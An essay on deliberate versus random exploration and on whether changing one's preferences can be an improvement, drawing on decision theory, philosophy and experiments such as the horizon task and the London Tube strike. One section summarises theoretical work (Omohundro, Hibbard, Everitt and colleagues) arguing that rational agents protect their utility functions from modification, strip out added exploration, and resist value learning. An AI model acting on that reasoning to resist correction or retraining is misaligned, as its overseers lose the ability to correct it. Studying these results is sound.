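Suppose someone goes out every evening. A jazz evening is worth 10 to her and an opera evening is worth 2. She knows that after ten operas she would come to love opera, and every opera evening after that would be worth 15. Jazz would still be worth 10.

If her utility function counts enjoyment, she can justify the ten operas by what she gains later. Each opera loses her 8, or 80 in total, and afterwards she gains 5 an evening. She breaks even after 16 further evenings and comes out ahead if there are more. A greedy agent, which never looks ahead, would choose jazz every evening and never reach the later gain.

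She already knows all the numbers in this example, so she has nothing to learn. She gains because hearing operas makes her enjoy them more. Her utility function stays the same, since it still ranks outcomes by how much she enjoys them. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker described a growing love of music in much this way, as a capacity for enjoyment that a listener builds up while her underlying preferences stay fixed.

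Random exploration would also give her the taste for opera, but slowly. Suppose she has 200 evenings and draws lots each time, with a one in ten chance of opera. She needs about 100 evenings to get through ten operas. If she then prefers opera but keeps drawing lots, now with a one in ten chance of jazz, her total comes to about 2,370. Going to ten operas in a row at the start and staying with opera gives 2,870. If the taste formed only after ten operas in a row, random exploration would face the same problem as in the corridor, because any given run of ten evenings would have a one in ten billion chance of being all opera.

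In practice she won't be sure that the taste will come. If she thinks the chance is only one in four, the ten operas gain her an average of 1.25 per later evening, and she needs more than 64 later evenings to come out ahead. But she may be able to tell after three operas whether it is working, and stop if it isn't. She then loses only 24 if it fails, which reduces her average loss from 80 to 38, and the attempt is worthwhile if she has at least 31 later evenings. So a deliberate agent can learn whether it is able to form a taste while trying to form it.

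Now suppose she values jazz itself rather than the pleasure it gives her. Her utility function gives 10 to a jazz evening and 2 to an opera evening, however her feelings about them change. She can foresee that after ten operas she would value opera evenings more and choose them. By her present function, she would then lose 8 every evening for the rest of her life.

| Plan for 200 evenings | If she values enjoyment | If she values jazz as such |
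|---|---|---|
| Jazz every evening | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Opera every evening | 2,870 | 400 |
| Toss a coin once to choose between these plans | 2,435 | 1,200 |

The woman who values enjoyment doesn't need the coin. The woman who values jazz as such would refuse to toss it, and would stay away from the opera even if the first ten tickets were free and she had nothing else to do. But if something did make her go ten times, her utility function would change and she would be glad she went. A random act can therefore lead to a choice she would never have made under her old utility function, but this doesn't settle whether the change is an improvement.

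Real people are often unsure which of these women they resemble. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if it doesn't derive from something else the person wants. They note that some researchers doubt whether fundamental preferences ever change. On that view, all apparent changes of heart come from new information or, as with the opera, from changed circumstances. If those researchers are right, deliberate exploration is always enough. Strohmaier and Messerli think that fundamental preferences do sometimes change, and the rest of the argument depends on cases where they do.

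### The case for acting without a reason

James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, gave the best-known defence of doing things without a good reason. His 1971 essay on the "technology of foolishness" described three articles of faith in modern society. NYU Stern's one-page summary, *The Technology of Foolishness*, lists them as the pre-existence of purpose (people start with goals), the necessity of consistency (they act in line with their beliefs and roles) and the primacy of rationality (they choose by working out the likely effects of what they might do).

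March accepted that this is often sensible but thought it leaves out where goals come from. According to *Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness* (2005), he pointed out that a rational choice rests on two guesses, one about its uncertain consequences and one about the chooser's uncertain future preferences. We have developed many techniques for improving the first guess and hardly any for the second. In an interview with Dong and Workiewicz, he said that he and his colleagues had found people's preferences somewhat unstable, generally inconsistent and not very precise. He added that when preferences change and conflict, it gets difficult to call behaviour intelligent for satisfying them.

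March proposed treating goals as hypotheses. A person who is unsure whether she wants to be generous might act generously for a while and see what she comes to think of it. He was lenient about hypocrisy for the same reason, since someone whose good intentions don't match his conduct may be trying out a better self. He also recommended play, a deliberate and temporary suspension of the usual rules to explore other possible rules, as a complement to reason. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) likewise concludes from his whole career that organisations need both rational procedures and "sensible foolishness".

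Play in March's sense is deliberate rather than random, because the player decides when to suspend the rules, for how long and usually in favour of what. In the interview he recommends experiments small enough to run for a while, so that the experimenter can commit to what works. He also warns that people learn too quickly from small samples and drop good things after an early failure, as the diner did with the new dish after one bad plate.

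Another of his observations, which he called the competency trap, also fits the opera example. How well you do at an activity depends on both its potential and your skill, and you get more skilled at whatever you already do. So you may keep preferring an activity that isn't the best one for you because you have never done a better one long enough to get good at it. An agent that knows about the trap can get out by practising something else on purpose.

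Whether someone can test a goal as a hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis is about. If the person who tries out generosity is testing whether a generous life would satisfy her, then she is uncertain about her own tastes, or is forming a new one, and she can judge the result by whether it satisfies her. If she has no such standard, it is unclear what could count as evidence for or against the hypothesis. She will end up with some attitude to generosity, but March gives her no way to tell whether she has found a better goal or just a different one.

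In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try experiments in living, as long as they don't harm others, because nobody is infallible about how to live and people learn what a way of life is worth by trying it. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer. By this test, opera would be better than jazz if nearly everyone who knew both preferred opera.

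Mill's test works best when experience only informs people. If it also changes them, people who know both pleasures are no longer neutral judges. Among listeners who have been to ten operas, those who have also been to 500 jazz evenings might prefer opera, while those who have been to 1,000 might prefer jazz. A person addicted to a drug has also experienced life with and without it. Mill could reply that an addict has lost the capacity to enjoy other things and so is not a competent judge, but he would then need a separate account of competence.

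His argument for variety is stronger when applied to a whole society. Each person can live only one life, but everyone can learn from how other people's lives turn out. Because people differ in character and circumstances, a society can get this variety even if they all follow their own inclinations instead of choosing their lives at random.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work towards values they don't yet fully have. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student already senses that the music is worth more than she gets from it. Callard calls her reason for taking the class proleptic, because it rests on an imperfect grasp of a value that she hopes to grasp better later. To keep herself listening, the student may promise herself chocolate or think of her grade,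 but she would think something had gone wrong if these remained her only reasons.

Callard thinks aspiration is rational even though the student's current values can't fully justify it. The full justification comes from the values of the person she is becoming. A decision theorist might answer that the student already wants to love the music, so her present utility function should include that want. Callard would say this overlooks how little the student understands of what she wants. On either view, the student acts deliberately. She picks a class, notices where her response falls short, and corrects it. If she had drawn a course at random from the whole catalogue and got accounting, she would have had no reason to stay.

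### When a changed utility function does better

In their 1984 paper *Coping with Complexity*, the political scientists Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod presented a model in which an agent does better because its utility function changes. A later discussion of the paper explains that the change helps because the agent's beliefs are wrong or incomplete.

Suppose, for example, that a shopkeeper wants only profit. An hour of checking stock earns her $20. An hour of chatting with customers earns her $30, because they come back, but she believes it earns only $5, so she spends her spare hours on the stock. Now suppose she comes to enjoy chatting for its own sake and values an hour of that pleasure at $20. An hour of chatting now seems worth $25 to her, so she chats and earns $10 more per hour than before, even though she still believes that chatting brings in only $5.

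The new function is better by the standard of the old one, which was profit, so the example is less of a challenge to deliberate exploration than it first seems. Her old function was fine, but she underestimated what chatting earns. Her new taste is useful because it happens to offset that error. If she had spent a few weeks chatting and compared her takings, she would have made the same gain without changing what she wanted.

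The new taste also had to be the right one. If she had come to love rearranging the window display, which earns nothing, the change would have cost her $20 an hour. A random change in wants could as easily hurt as help. For such changes to help regularly, something must make them more likely when an activity turns out well, and that already requires a way to measure how well it turned out.

### Why a maximiser keeps the function it has

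If the shopkeeper could choose her tastes in advance, she would turn down a taste for chatting, because she thinks an hour of chatting earns $15 less than an hour with the stock. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all systems that pursue goals rationally will try to protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that wants jazz, for example, can expect more jazz if its future self wants jazz too.

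In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard formalized this argument. His agent changes itself only if the change strictly increases expected utility, as measured by its current utility function. He proved that such an agent will never modify its utility function or its discounting. He thought it reasonable to require a strict increase because changing oneself takes effort.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the result depends on how an agent evaluates its own future. Suppose a diner who now eats chicken worth 0.6 to her can take a pill that would make every meal worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, all her future meals, including the current one, count as much as ten meals now. After taking the pill, she would no longer care what she ate and would order the cheapest dish, which is worth 0.2 by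 her present utility function.

| Kind of agent | How it evaluates the pill | Without the pill | With the pill | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have later | 6 | 10 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present function, taking the change in behaviour into account | 6 | 2 | Refuses |

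Everitt and his co-authors proved that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score. An ignorant agent may change itself by accident, because it sees no difference between changing and staying the same. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally well by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as running faster. This result for realistic agents is stronger than Hibbard's, because it holds for all optimal policies and doesn't need his rule that every change must bring a strict gain.

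These theorems assume that the agent knows which of its actions will change it and how. They also assume that it makes the changes itself, so they don't cover someone else changing its function. Finally, they assume that the rest of the world doesn't react to what goes on inside the agent. Without this last assumption, an agent could have a good reason to change its function. Suppose a rich patron will pay for a jazz club to open every night forever, provided that one particular jazz lover sincerely comes to prefer opera. If the jazz lover wants as much jazz in the world as possible, changing her function is the better choice by her present one.

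The assumption that the agent knows the effects of changing itself is the least realistic for people, who can't predict every experience that will change them. Someone who values jazz for its own sake may go to an opera to please a friend without suspecting that it will change what she values. Everitt and colleagues say that future work should drop this assumption and let the agent learn these effects. The current theorems describe what a maximiser would choose if it could foresee the change, but not how often its utility function would change in ways it didn't foresee.

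The realistic agent also judges by its own beliefs, which may be wrong, as the shopkeeper's were. Designers can add epsilon-greedy exploration or Thompson sampling to an agent that would otherwise stop exploring too early. But Everitt and his co-authors argue that these additions typically lower expected utility as the agent calculates it, so a realistic agent that can rewrite itself may remove them.

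They make a similar point about agents that are supposed to learn what to value. If learning works by replacing the utility function, a realistic agent will want to prevent the learning, because later functions would steer the agent away from what it wants now. The diner with the durian has no such motive and welcomes the bite, because her function stays the same and she is only finding out what satisfies it.

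### By what standard is the new function better?

By definition, a maximiser judges by its present utility function, but this doesn't prove that it should. Villiger (2024) surveys the philosophical debate about whether a person should go by her past, present or transformed preferences.

Isaacs holds that an agent whose preferences would change should go by her present ones. Strohmaier and Messerli test this on Anne, who would rather travel than have a child but believes she would prefer family life if she had one. On Isaacs's view, she should travel. One can add that sensible present preferences already take later ones into account. Someone who learns he will want to retire and go fishing may start saving now, so counting his future wishes separately would count them twice. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people sometimes disagree with their future selves. A man who is proud of his work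 might save less so that his older self can't afford to stop.

If Anne went by her later preferences instead, she would first have to know which ones, because they depend on what she chooses. She will probably be glad she had the child if she has it, and glad she travelled if she travels. Her approval isn't certain, since Strohmaier and Messerli cite a study in which about a fifth of parents regretted having children. But even certain approval would prove little, because any thorough enough change in her preferences would produce it. The diner who took the pill, for example, would approve of it completely.

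When two selves have different utility functions, comparing how satisfied they would be requires a further assumption about how the two scales match. For the woman who values enjoyment, 15 is more than 10 because one function measures both. But for the woman who values jazz as such, the 10 comes from her present function and the 15 from a later one. The scale of a utility function is a convention, so halving all the later numbers would turn the 15 into 7.5 without changing anything the later self would choose.

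Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested asking which preferences you would prefer to have. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and he can use the second desire as a standard for changing the first. The tofu diner might likewise have wished that she cared more about animals. Coming to care more would then have been an improvement by a standard she already held, and she could have pursued it on purpose, for instance by visiting a farm. But a higher-order preference like this is still one of her current preferences, and it can change too. Strohmaier and Messerli ask what gives it authority. It also doesn't help if she has never thought about which tastes she would like to have.

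Pettigrew proposes that a person should weigh up the values of her past, present and future selves. The woman who values jazz as such could try this, supposing that she has somehow matched the scales. Leave aside her past selves and the first ten evenings. An evening at the opera is worth 2 to her present self and 15 to the self she would become. If the later self gets a weight of w and the present self gets the rest, the opera evening is worth

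2(1 − w) + 15w = 2 + 13w

A jazz evening is worth 10 to both the present self and the self who never changed. Opera is therefore the better choice if w, the weight on the later self, is greater than 8/13, or about 62 percent. With equal weights she should stay with jazz, but with a weight of three quarters on the later self she should go to the opera.

The choice here depends on the weights, and she needs some basis for setting them. People usually give much more weight to the near future than to the distant future, and hardly any to their past selves, though some philosophers think that every stage of life should count equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Paul. The first is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she must balance, which seems the wrong attitude to one's own life. The second is that his approach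 requires comparing utility between the selves. Pettigrew has a method for matching their scales, but it is an open question whether it or any other method succeeds.

Some people would give a future self no weight at all. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him give up his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should think that he has ceased to exist. It would be odd to tell him that the inheritance will improve his utility function because the rich landowner will be content with the new one.

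### Whether chance supplies a standard

Sending a jazz lover to the opera on a coin flip can eventually change what she wants, but she still needs a way to judge whether to keep the new taste. If she judges by her old utility function, she will keep only changes that bring her more of what she wanted before, so she is still searching with the function she already had. If she judges by the new one, she will nearly always keep it. Omohundro's argument applies to the new function too, since an agent that wants opera can expect more opera if it goes on wanting it. Her reluctance to change back is therefore not evidence that the change was an improvement.

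Campbell's theory of discovery needed selection as well as variation for this reason. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts worse solutions at random, but it measures them all on one fixed scale. If that scale also changed at random, the search would keep moving but would have no consistent direction of improvement. People who let a coin settle a major decision, as some did in an experiment on life choices, still need some standard to judge how it turned out.

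Chance can be useful to someone who already has a standard but doesn't trust herself to apply it. Suppose the jazz lover decides that her tastes are too narrow and wants to love more kinds of music. Left to choose, she might keep picking the opera that sounds most like jazz. If she drew each evening's programme from a hat, her old taste would have less influence on what she heard. She would be acting at random, but for a reason she had before the draw, and she would know what to look for afterwards. A season ticket would have the same effect, because the opera house would choose the programme.

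## Experiments with people

A diner who passes over her favourite dish may have been curious about the alternative or just chosen carelessly, and she may not know which. Psychologists have used simple games to try to tell these explanations apart. Economists have studied people who gave up their usual choice because of a strike or a coin toss, to see whether they found something better.

### The horizon task

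In an ordinary bandit problem, people mostly choose the option that has given good rewards. They soon know much more about it than about the other, so the less familiar option usually also looks worse. Someone who chooses the less familiar option may want to learn about it or may be making a mistake.

Wilson, Geana and colleagues avoided this problem with the horizon task in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). A player chooses between two slot machines. Each gives between 1 and 100 points a turn, around an average that stays fixed for the whole game. On the first four turns, the screen shows her which machine to play, so the experimenters control what she knows before her first free choice. She then gets either one free choice or six, and she knows from the start how many she will have.

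The researchers compare only her first free choice in each game. She can use what she learns from it if five more choices follow, but not if it is her last. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that using the one-choice games as a baseline also allows for differences between people. Someone who always likes unfamiliar machines, or always chooses erratically, will do so in both kinds of game, so the researchers count as exploration only what she does more of when she has more choices left.

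| Instructed turns | Choice the researchers count | What an increase in long games indicates |
|---|---|---|
| One machine once, the other three times | The machine she has played once | Deliberate exploration |
| Each machine twice | The machine with the lower average so far | Random exploration |

When a participant has played each machine twice, she would learn about as much from another turn on either one. Wanting to learn therefore gives her no reason to choose the one that looks worse.

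In the original experiment, 31 students played 320 games each. They did more of both kinds of exploration in the long games, where they had six choices left. In these games, they took the less familiar machine about half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower, as if the information were worth 8 points. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 valued information more in the long games and 28 chose more erratically in them.

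The researchers describe the choice with a small model, in which the player takes the right-hand machine if the following sum is positive:

ΔQ = ΔR + A·ΔI + b + n

ΔR is how many more points the right-hand machine has given on average than the left-hand one. ΔI is +1 if the right-hand machine is the less familiar one, −1 if it is the more familiar one, and 0 if the player knows both equally well. A is the value she puts on information, in points, b is any preference for the right-hand side of the screen, and n is noise. Deliberate exploration raises A, which shifts her choices towards the unfamiliar machine. Random exploration increases the spread of n, which makes her choices depend less on the points. For example, suppose a player knows both machines equally well and chooses the one with the lower average 8 percent of the time when the gap is 10 points. If the spread of her noise doubles,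 she will choose it 22 percent of the time.

Wilson and his co-authors also worked out that an ideal player would value information, though less than the students did, and would choose without noise. So the experiment shows that people choose more erratically when exploration is useful, but not that they gain anything by it. The researchers suggest that noise may partly make up for valuing information too much or too little. Randomness would then help only players whose deliberate exploration was already flawed.

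### Two kinds of uncertainty

Samuel Gershman separated the two kinds of exploration in another way. A player can be more uncertain about one option than about the other, or very uncertain about both. Suppose she estimates that machine A gives 50 points on average and machine B gives 40. Thompson sampling picks B about 8 percent of the time if the standard deviation of her belief about each average is 5 points, and about 36 percent of the time if it is 20, because its random draws are then more spread out.

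A rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty responds differently. If the bonus is one standard deviation, it cancels out whenever the player is equally uncertain about both machines, and she always takes A. But if the standard deviation is 5 for A and 20 for B, the totals are 50 + 5 = 55 for A and 40 + 20 = 60 for B, and she takes B.

Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, found evidence for both patterns in two experiments, and a hybrid of the two rules described people's choices best. People also seem to combine demanding strategies like these with simpler ones, according to *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, whose models include a preference for new options and an epsilon-greedy component. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* uses similar models and finds that people use these simpler strategies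 less as they grow up.

Some evidence suggests that deliberate and random exploration depend on different processes in the brain. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, researchers used magnetic pulses to inhibit a region at the front of the brain, and people then explored less on purpose but just as much at random. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that how strongly people discount later rewards is related only to deliberate exploration. This makes sense, since the benefit of a deliberate trial can only come later. Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues reviewed the wider research and concluded that many organisms use both strategies.

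The evidence on deliberate exploration is mixed. Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues point out in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* that some studies have found that people seek uncertainty, others that they are indifferent to it, and others that they avoid it. Results from their own bandit task suggest that uncertainty affects choices in several ways, which differ from person to person. A person's exploration in such games also seems to reveal little about the rest of her life. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* reports no link between exploration and assessments of personality or mental health.

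### How random the noise is

Luo and colleagues warned that researchers can mistake regular behaviour for noise if their model is too simple to capture it. Suppose a player avoids any machine whose last payoff ended in a 7. Her choices follow a rule, but a researcher who looks only at averages will conclude that she sometimes chooses at random.

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, tested for such hidden rules by giving players the same game twice, with the same instructed turns and the same payoffs, several minutes apart so that players wouldn't notice. A player who follows a rule based on what is on the screen, however strange the rule, should make the same choice both times, while a player who chooses at random each time will sometimes choose differently. If she takes the worse-looking machine 20 percent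 of the time, independently on each occasion, her choices will differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the pairs.

Eighty students took part, and Wang and Wilson excluded 15 who hadn't clearly done better than chance. The other 65 played an average of about 65 repeated pairs each. They explored more in the long games, both deliberately and erratically, which replicates the 2014 result. Their choices differed between repetitions less often than they would under independent noise, but far more often than under a fixed rule.

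Wang and Wilson estimate that what the player saw in the game accounts for about 14 percent of the noise, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 29 percent, so up to 86 percent may be random. The 14 percent is probably too low. When they tested their method on simulated players, it recovered only about 68 percent of the true standard deviation of this part of the noise. Correcting for that would raise the share to roughly a quarter.

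The rest may not all be random either. Wang and Wilson mention where players look, how long they look there, and whether they are fidgeting or scratching their noses. A player may also follow a strategy across several games or remember an earlier game. All of this could have definite causes and still differ between two repetitions. The experiment therefore shows only that most of the noise is unpredictable to someone who knows only what was on the screen. The percentages also divide up just the noise, so they don't measure how much of all exploration is deliberate. Deliberate exploration and noise have no obvious common scale, since deliberate exploration shifts the choices and noise makes them less sensitive to the points.

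Wang and Wilson found that both parts of the noise grew by about the same proportion when players had more choices left. To explain this, they suggest that a player may give the points less weight in long games, without adding any randomness to her decision. If she treats a 10-point difference as if it were 5 points, and the noise stays the same, her choices will look exactly as they would if the noise had doubled. In the earlier example, she would take the worse-looking machine 22 percent of the time instead of 8 percent.

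This also makes the two kinds of exploration harder to distinguish. If a player gives the points half as much weight but wants information as much as before, her value of information, which the model expresses in points, will also appear to double. A single change in how much she cares about the next payoff could then look like an increase in both deliberate and random exploration. Such a change can't easily explain why the magnetic pulses reduced only one of them.

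The noise has several possible sources even when the measurements are clear. Wang and Wilson suggest that players may make more errors in long games because the best choice is harder to work out. The noise may also depend on how much evidence a person gathers before choosing. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* proposes this as the reason older adults explore less at random.

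### Mistakes in learning

A player can also appear to be exploring when she is choosing the option she believes is best. Suppose she thinks one machine pays 50 points on average and another pays 53. The first machine now pays 70. If she moves her estimate by exactly a fifth of the surprise, it rises to 54, and she should play that machine next. But she calculates roughly and gets 52, so she plays the other machine, which is the greedy choice by her own estimates. An observer who calculated 54 will think she passed over the better option, and may attribute this to exploration.

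In 2019 the neuroscientist Valentin Wyart and several colleagues reported that most choices of this kind come from such errors in learning. They tested 59 people in two experiments. In one condition, players saw what both options paid, so they didn't have to choose an option to learn about it. The model that best fit their choices always took the option with the highest estimate but made errors in updating those estimates. When players saw only the payoff of the option they chose, the best-fitting model also included some random choice. So players probably did explore at random when it could be useful, but much less than researchers would infer if they assumed perfect learning.

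Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, followed this up with two samples of 200 adults each, of whom 154 and 142 remained after exclusions. The average payoffs stayed the same in some games but shifted over time in others, where an option that had become worse could later improve. In both samples, people chose more erratically when payoffs shifted, but they made smaller errors in learning.

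People who chose more erratically switched between the options much more often, while those who made larger learning errors switched slightly less often, although they also did worse. This fits how the two sources of noise work, because a random choice affects a single turn, while a wrong estimate persists and can keep the player on the wrong option. Lee and colleagues argue from simulations that both adjustments are sensible when payoffs shift, because there is more to gain from checking the other option and each new payoff deserves more careful attention.

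Learning errors don't explain the 2014 result on long games as easily. Players had seen the same kinds of payoffs before their first free choice whether they had one choice left or six, so learning errors would have to be larger in the long games to explain the difference. That is possible, since players knew the length of the game during the instructed turns and could have paid less attention when they expected more chances later.

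Random choice can still improve results for a simple learner. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults matched the randomness of their choices to how changeable the environment was, which earned them more rewards. Anxiety made people worse at this adjustment. The study comes closest to showing that randomness helps, but its benchmark is a particular kind of learning program, which also does better with more random choice when the environment changes. A player who kept track of how long ago she had checked each option could decide on purpose when to check it again, and the comparison doesn't show that random choice would beat this.

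### The Underground strike

Players in laboratory experiments know that there are two machines and how many turns they have left. But a London commuter may have used the same route for years without asking whether there was a better one. In February 2014, a strike on the Underground made many commuters try other routes.

A London Tube strike disrupted some journeys and not others, which let Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) compare affected commuters with the rest. Their paper, *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, estimates that a significant fraction of commuters were not using their best route. Their magazine summary, *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), reports that around one in 20 of the commuters who had to experiment kept their new route after the strike.

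One in 20 is a small share, but it can be enough to make a trial worthwhile. Suppose trying a different route takes 10 minutes longer on average, and there is a one in 20 chance that it will save her 4 minutes on every later trip. The trial then saves her an average of 0.2 minutes per later trip. If she makes ten trips a week, she breaks even after five weeks. Over 450 later trips she can expect to save 90 minutes in return for the 10 she gave up. (The share who switched comes from the study, but the minutes are made up.)

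The researchers also concluded that the strike made the whole network more efficient. In a University of Cambridge news release, Larcom said the net gains came from the disruption itself. Willems added that if the rest of us experiment as little as London commuters, we may benefit in the long run when something keeps us from getting what we want.

The strike took away these commuters' usual routes, and they picked the best of what remained using what they knew about the network, not at random. A random draw from all possible routes would have sent many of them far out of their way. The study therefore shows a benefit of being forced to try an alternative. It also suggests that people did too little deliberate exploration, since any commuter could have tried their second choice on an ordinary morning, probably with less crowding than during a strike.

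Some people were using a worse route, but this doesn't prove they had explored too little. Even someone who explores optimally can give up the better option after an unlucky trial, as the diner did with the new dish, or decide that searching isn't worth the trouble. An earlier version of *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* dismissed the trouble of searching as an explanation and concluded that people seem to experiment too little in normal times. The published version is a little more cautious, and says that the trouble of searching alone is unlikely to explain the behaviour.

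The published version also found a stronger effect among commuters in areas where the Underground map is more distorted. The map moves stations to make the lines easier to follow, so two stations can look much farther apart than they are. Commuters there had probably misjudged good routes and ruled them out, as the diner did with the jungle curry. A more accurate map could have corrected some of these mistakes without anyone having to take a worse train first.

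The commuters seem to have explored too little, while the students in the horizon task valued information more than an ideal player would. One likely reason for the difference is that the laboratory game makes the option of exploring hard to miss. The screen shows both machines, a record of their payoffs and the number of choices left. A commuter has to think of the alternative herself, on a morning when she mainly wants to get to work. Laboratory results may therefore be a poor guide to how often people explore when nobody asks them to choose.

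### Tossing a coin about one's life

Levitt (2021), in *Heads or Tails*, studied people who let chance decide. According to *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Levitt used his website to invite people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin. Their decisions could be as large as a divorce or as small as a new hair colour. One side of the coin meant making the change, and the other meant leaving things as they were.

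People were free to ignore the coin toss, but it influenced what they did. On important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, those whose toss came up for change were more likely to make the change. They were also more satisfied with their decision, and happier six months later, than those whose toss came up against it.

Levitt needed the coin to find out whether making a change caused people to be happier. People who made a change were happier afterwards, but Levitt notes that this alone doesn't show that the change was the cause. Someone with a good job offer is more likely to resign, and would probably have had better prospects anyway. As in any randomised experiment, the coin creates two groups that should be alike on average except for how the coin landed.

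Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 percent of people whose toss comes up "change" make the change, compared with 40 percent of those whose toss comes up "stay". Suppose also that average happiness on a ten-point scale is 7.2 among everyone who tossed "change" and 7.0 among everyone who tossed "stay". The toss altered what 20 people in every 100 did. If it affected happiness in no other way, those 20 account for the whole difference of 0.2, so the change made each of them happier by 1 point on average. This reasoning fails if the result of the toss itself affects how people feel, for instance if someone who tossed "change" but stayed keeps wondering whether she should have followed the toss.

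Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. His study supports correcting that caution, but not by tossing coins. The people who did better were those whose coin came up for change, and half of all tosses come up the other way. If making the change adds 1 point of happiness on average, someone who always obeys a fair coin gains half a point on average compared with staying as she is. Someone who makes the change whenever she can't decide gains the full point without a coin. The randomness mainly helped Levitt to measure people's caution.

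A coin might still help a person who accepts this advice but can't bring herself to follow it, much as the hat helped the jazz lover who didn't trust her own picks. A friend who told her to resign might help just as much.

The result applies only to people like Levitt's volunteers, who were already considering a change, couldn't decide, came across his invitation and were willing to consult a coin. Someone who is sure she wants to keep her job usually has a good reason, and nothing in the study suggests she should leave. Even among the undecided, some people may have made a bad mistake despite the average gain.

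The happiness figures are also self-reported. Someone who has just ended a long relationship has a motive to believe she was right, and someone whose change went badly may be less willing to answer a survey about it. If the change altered what a participant wants, she rates her life by her new preferences.
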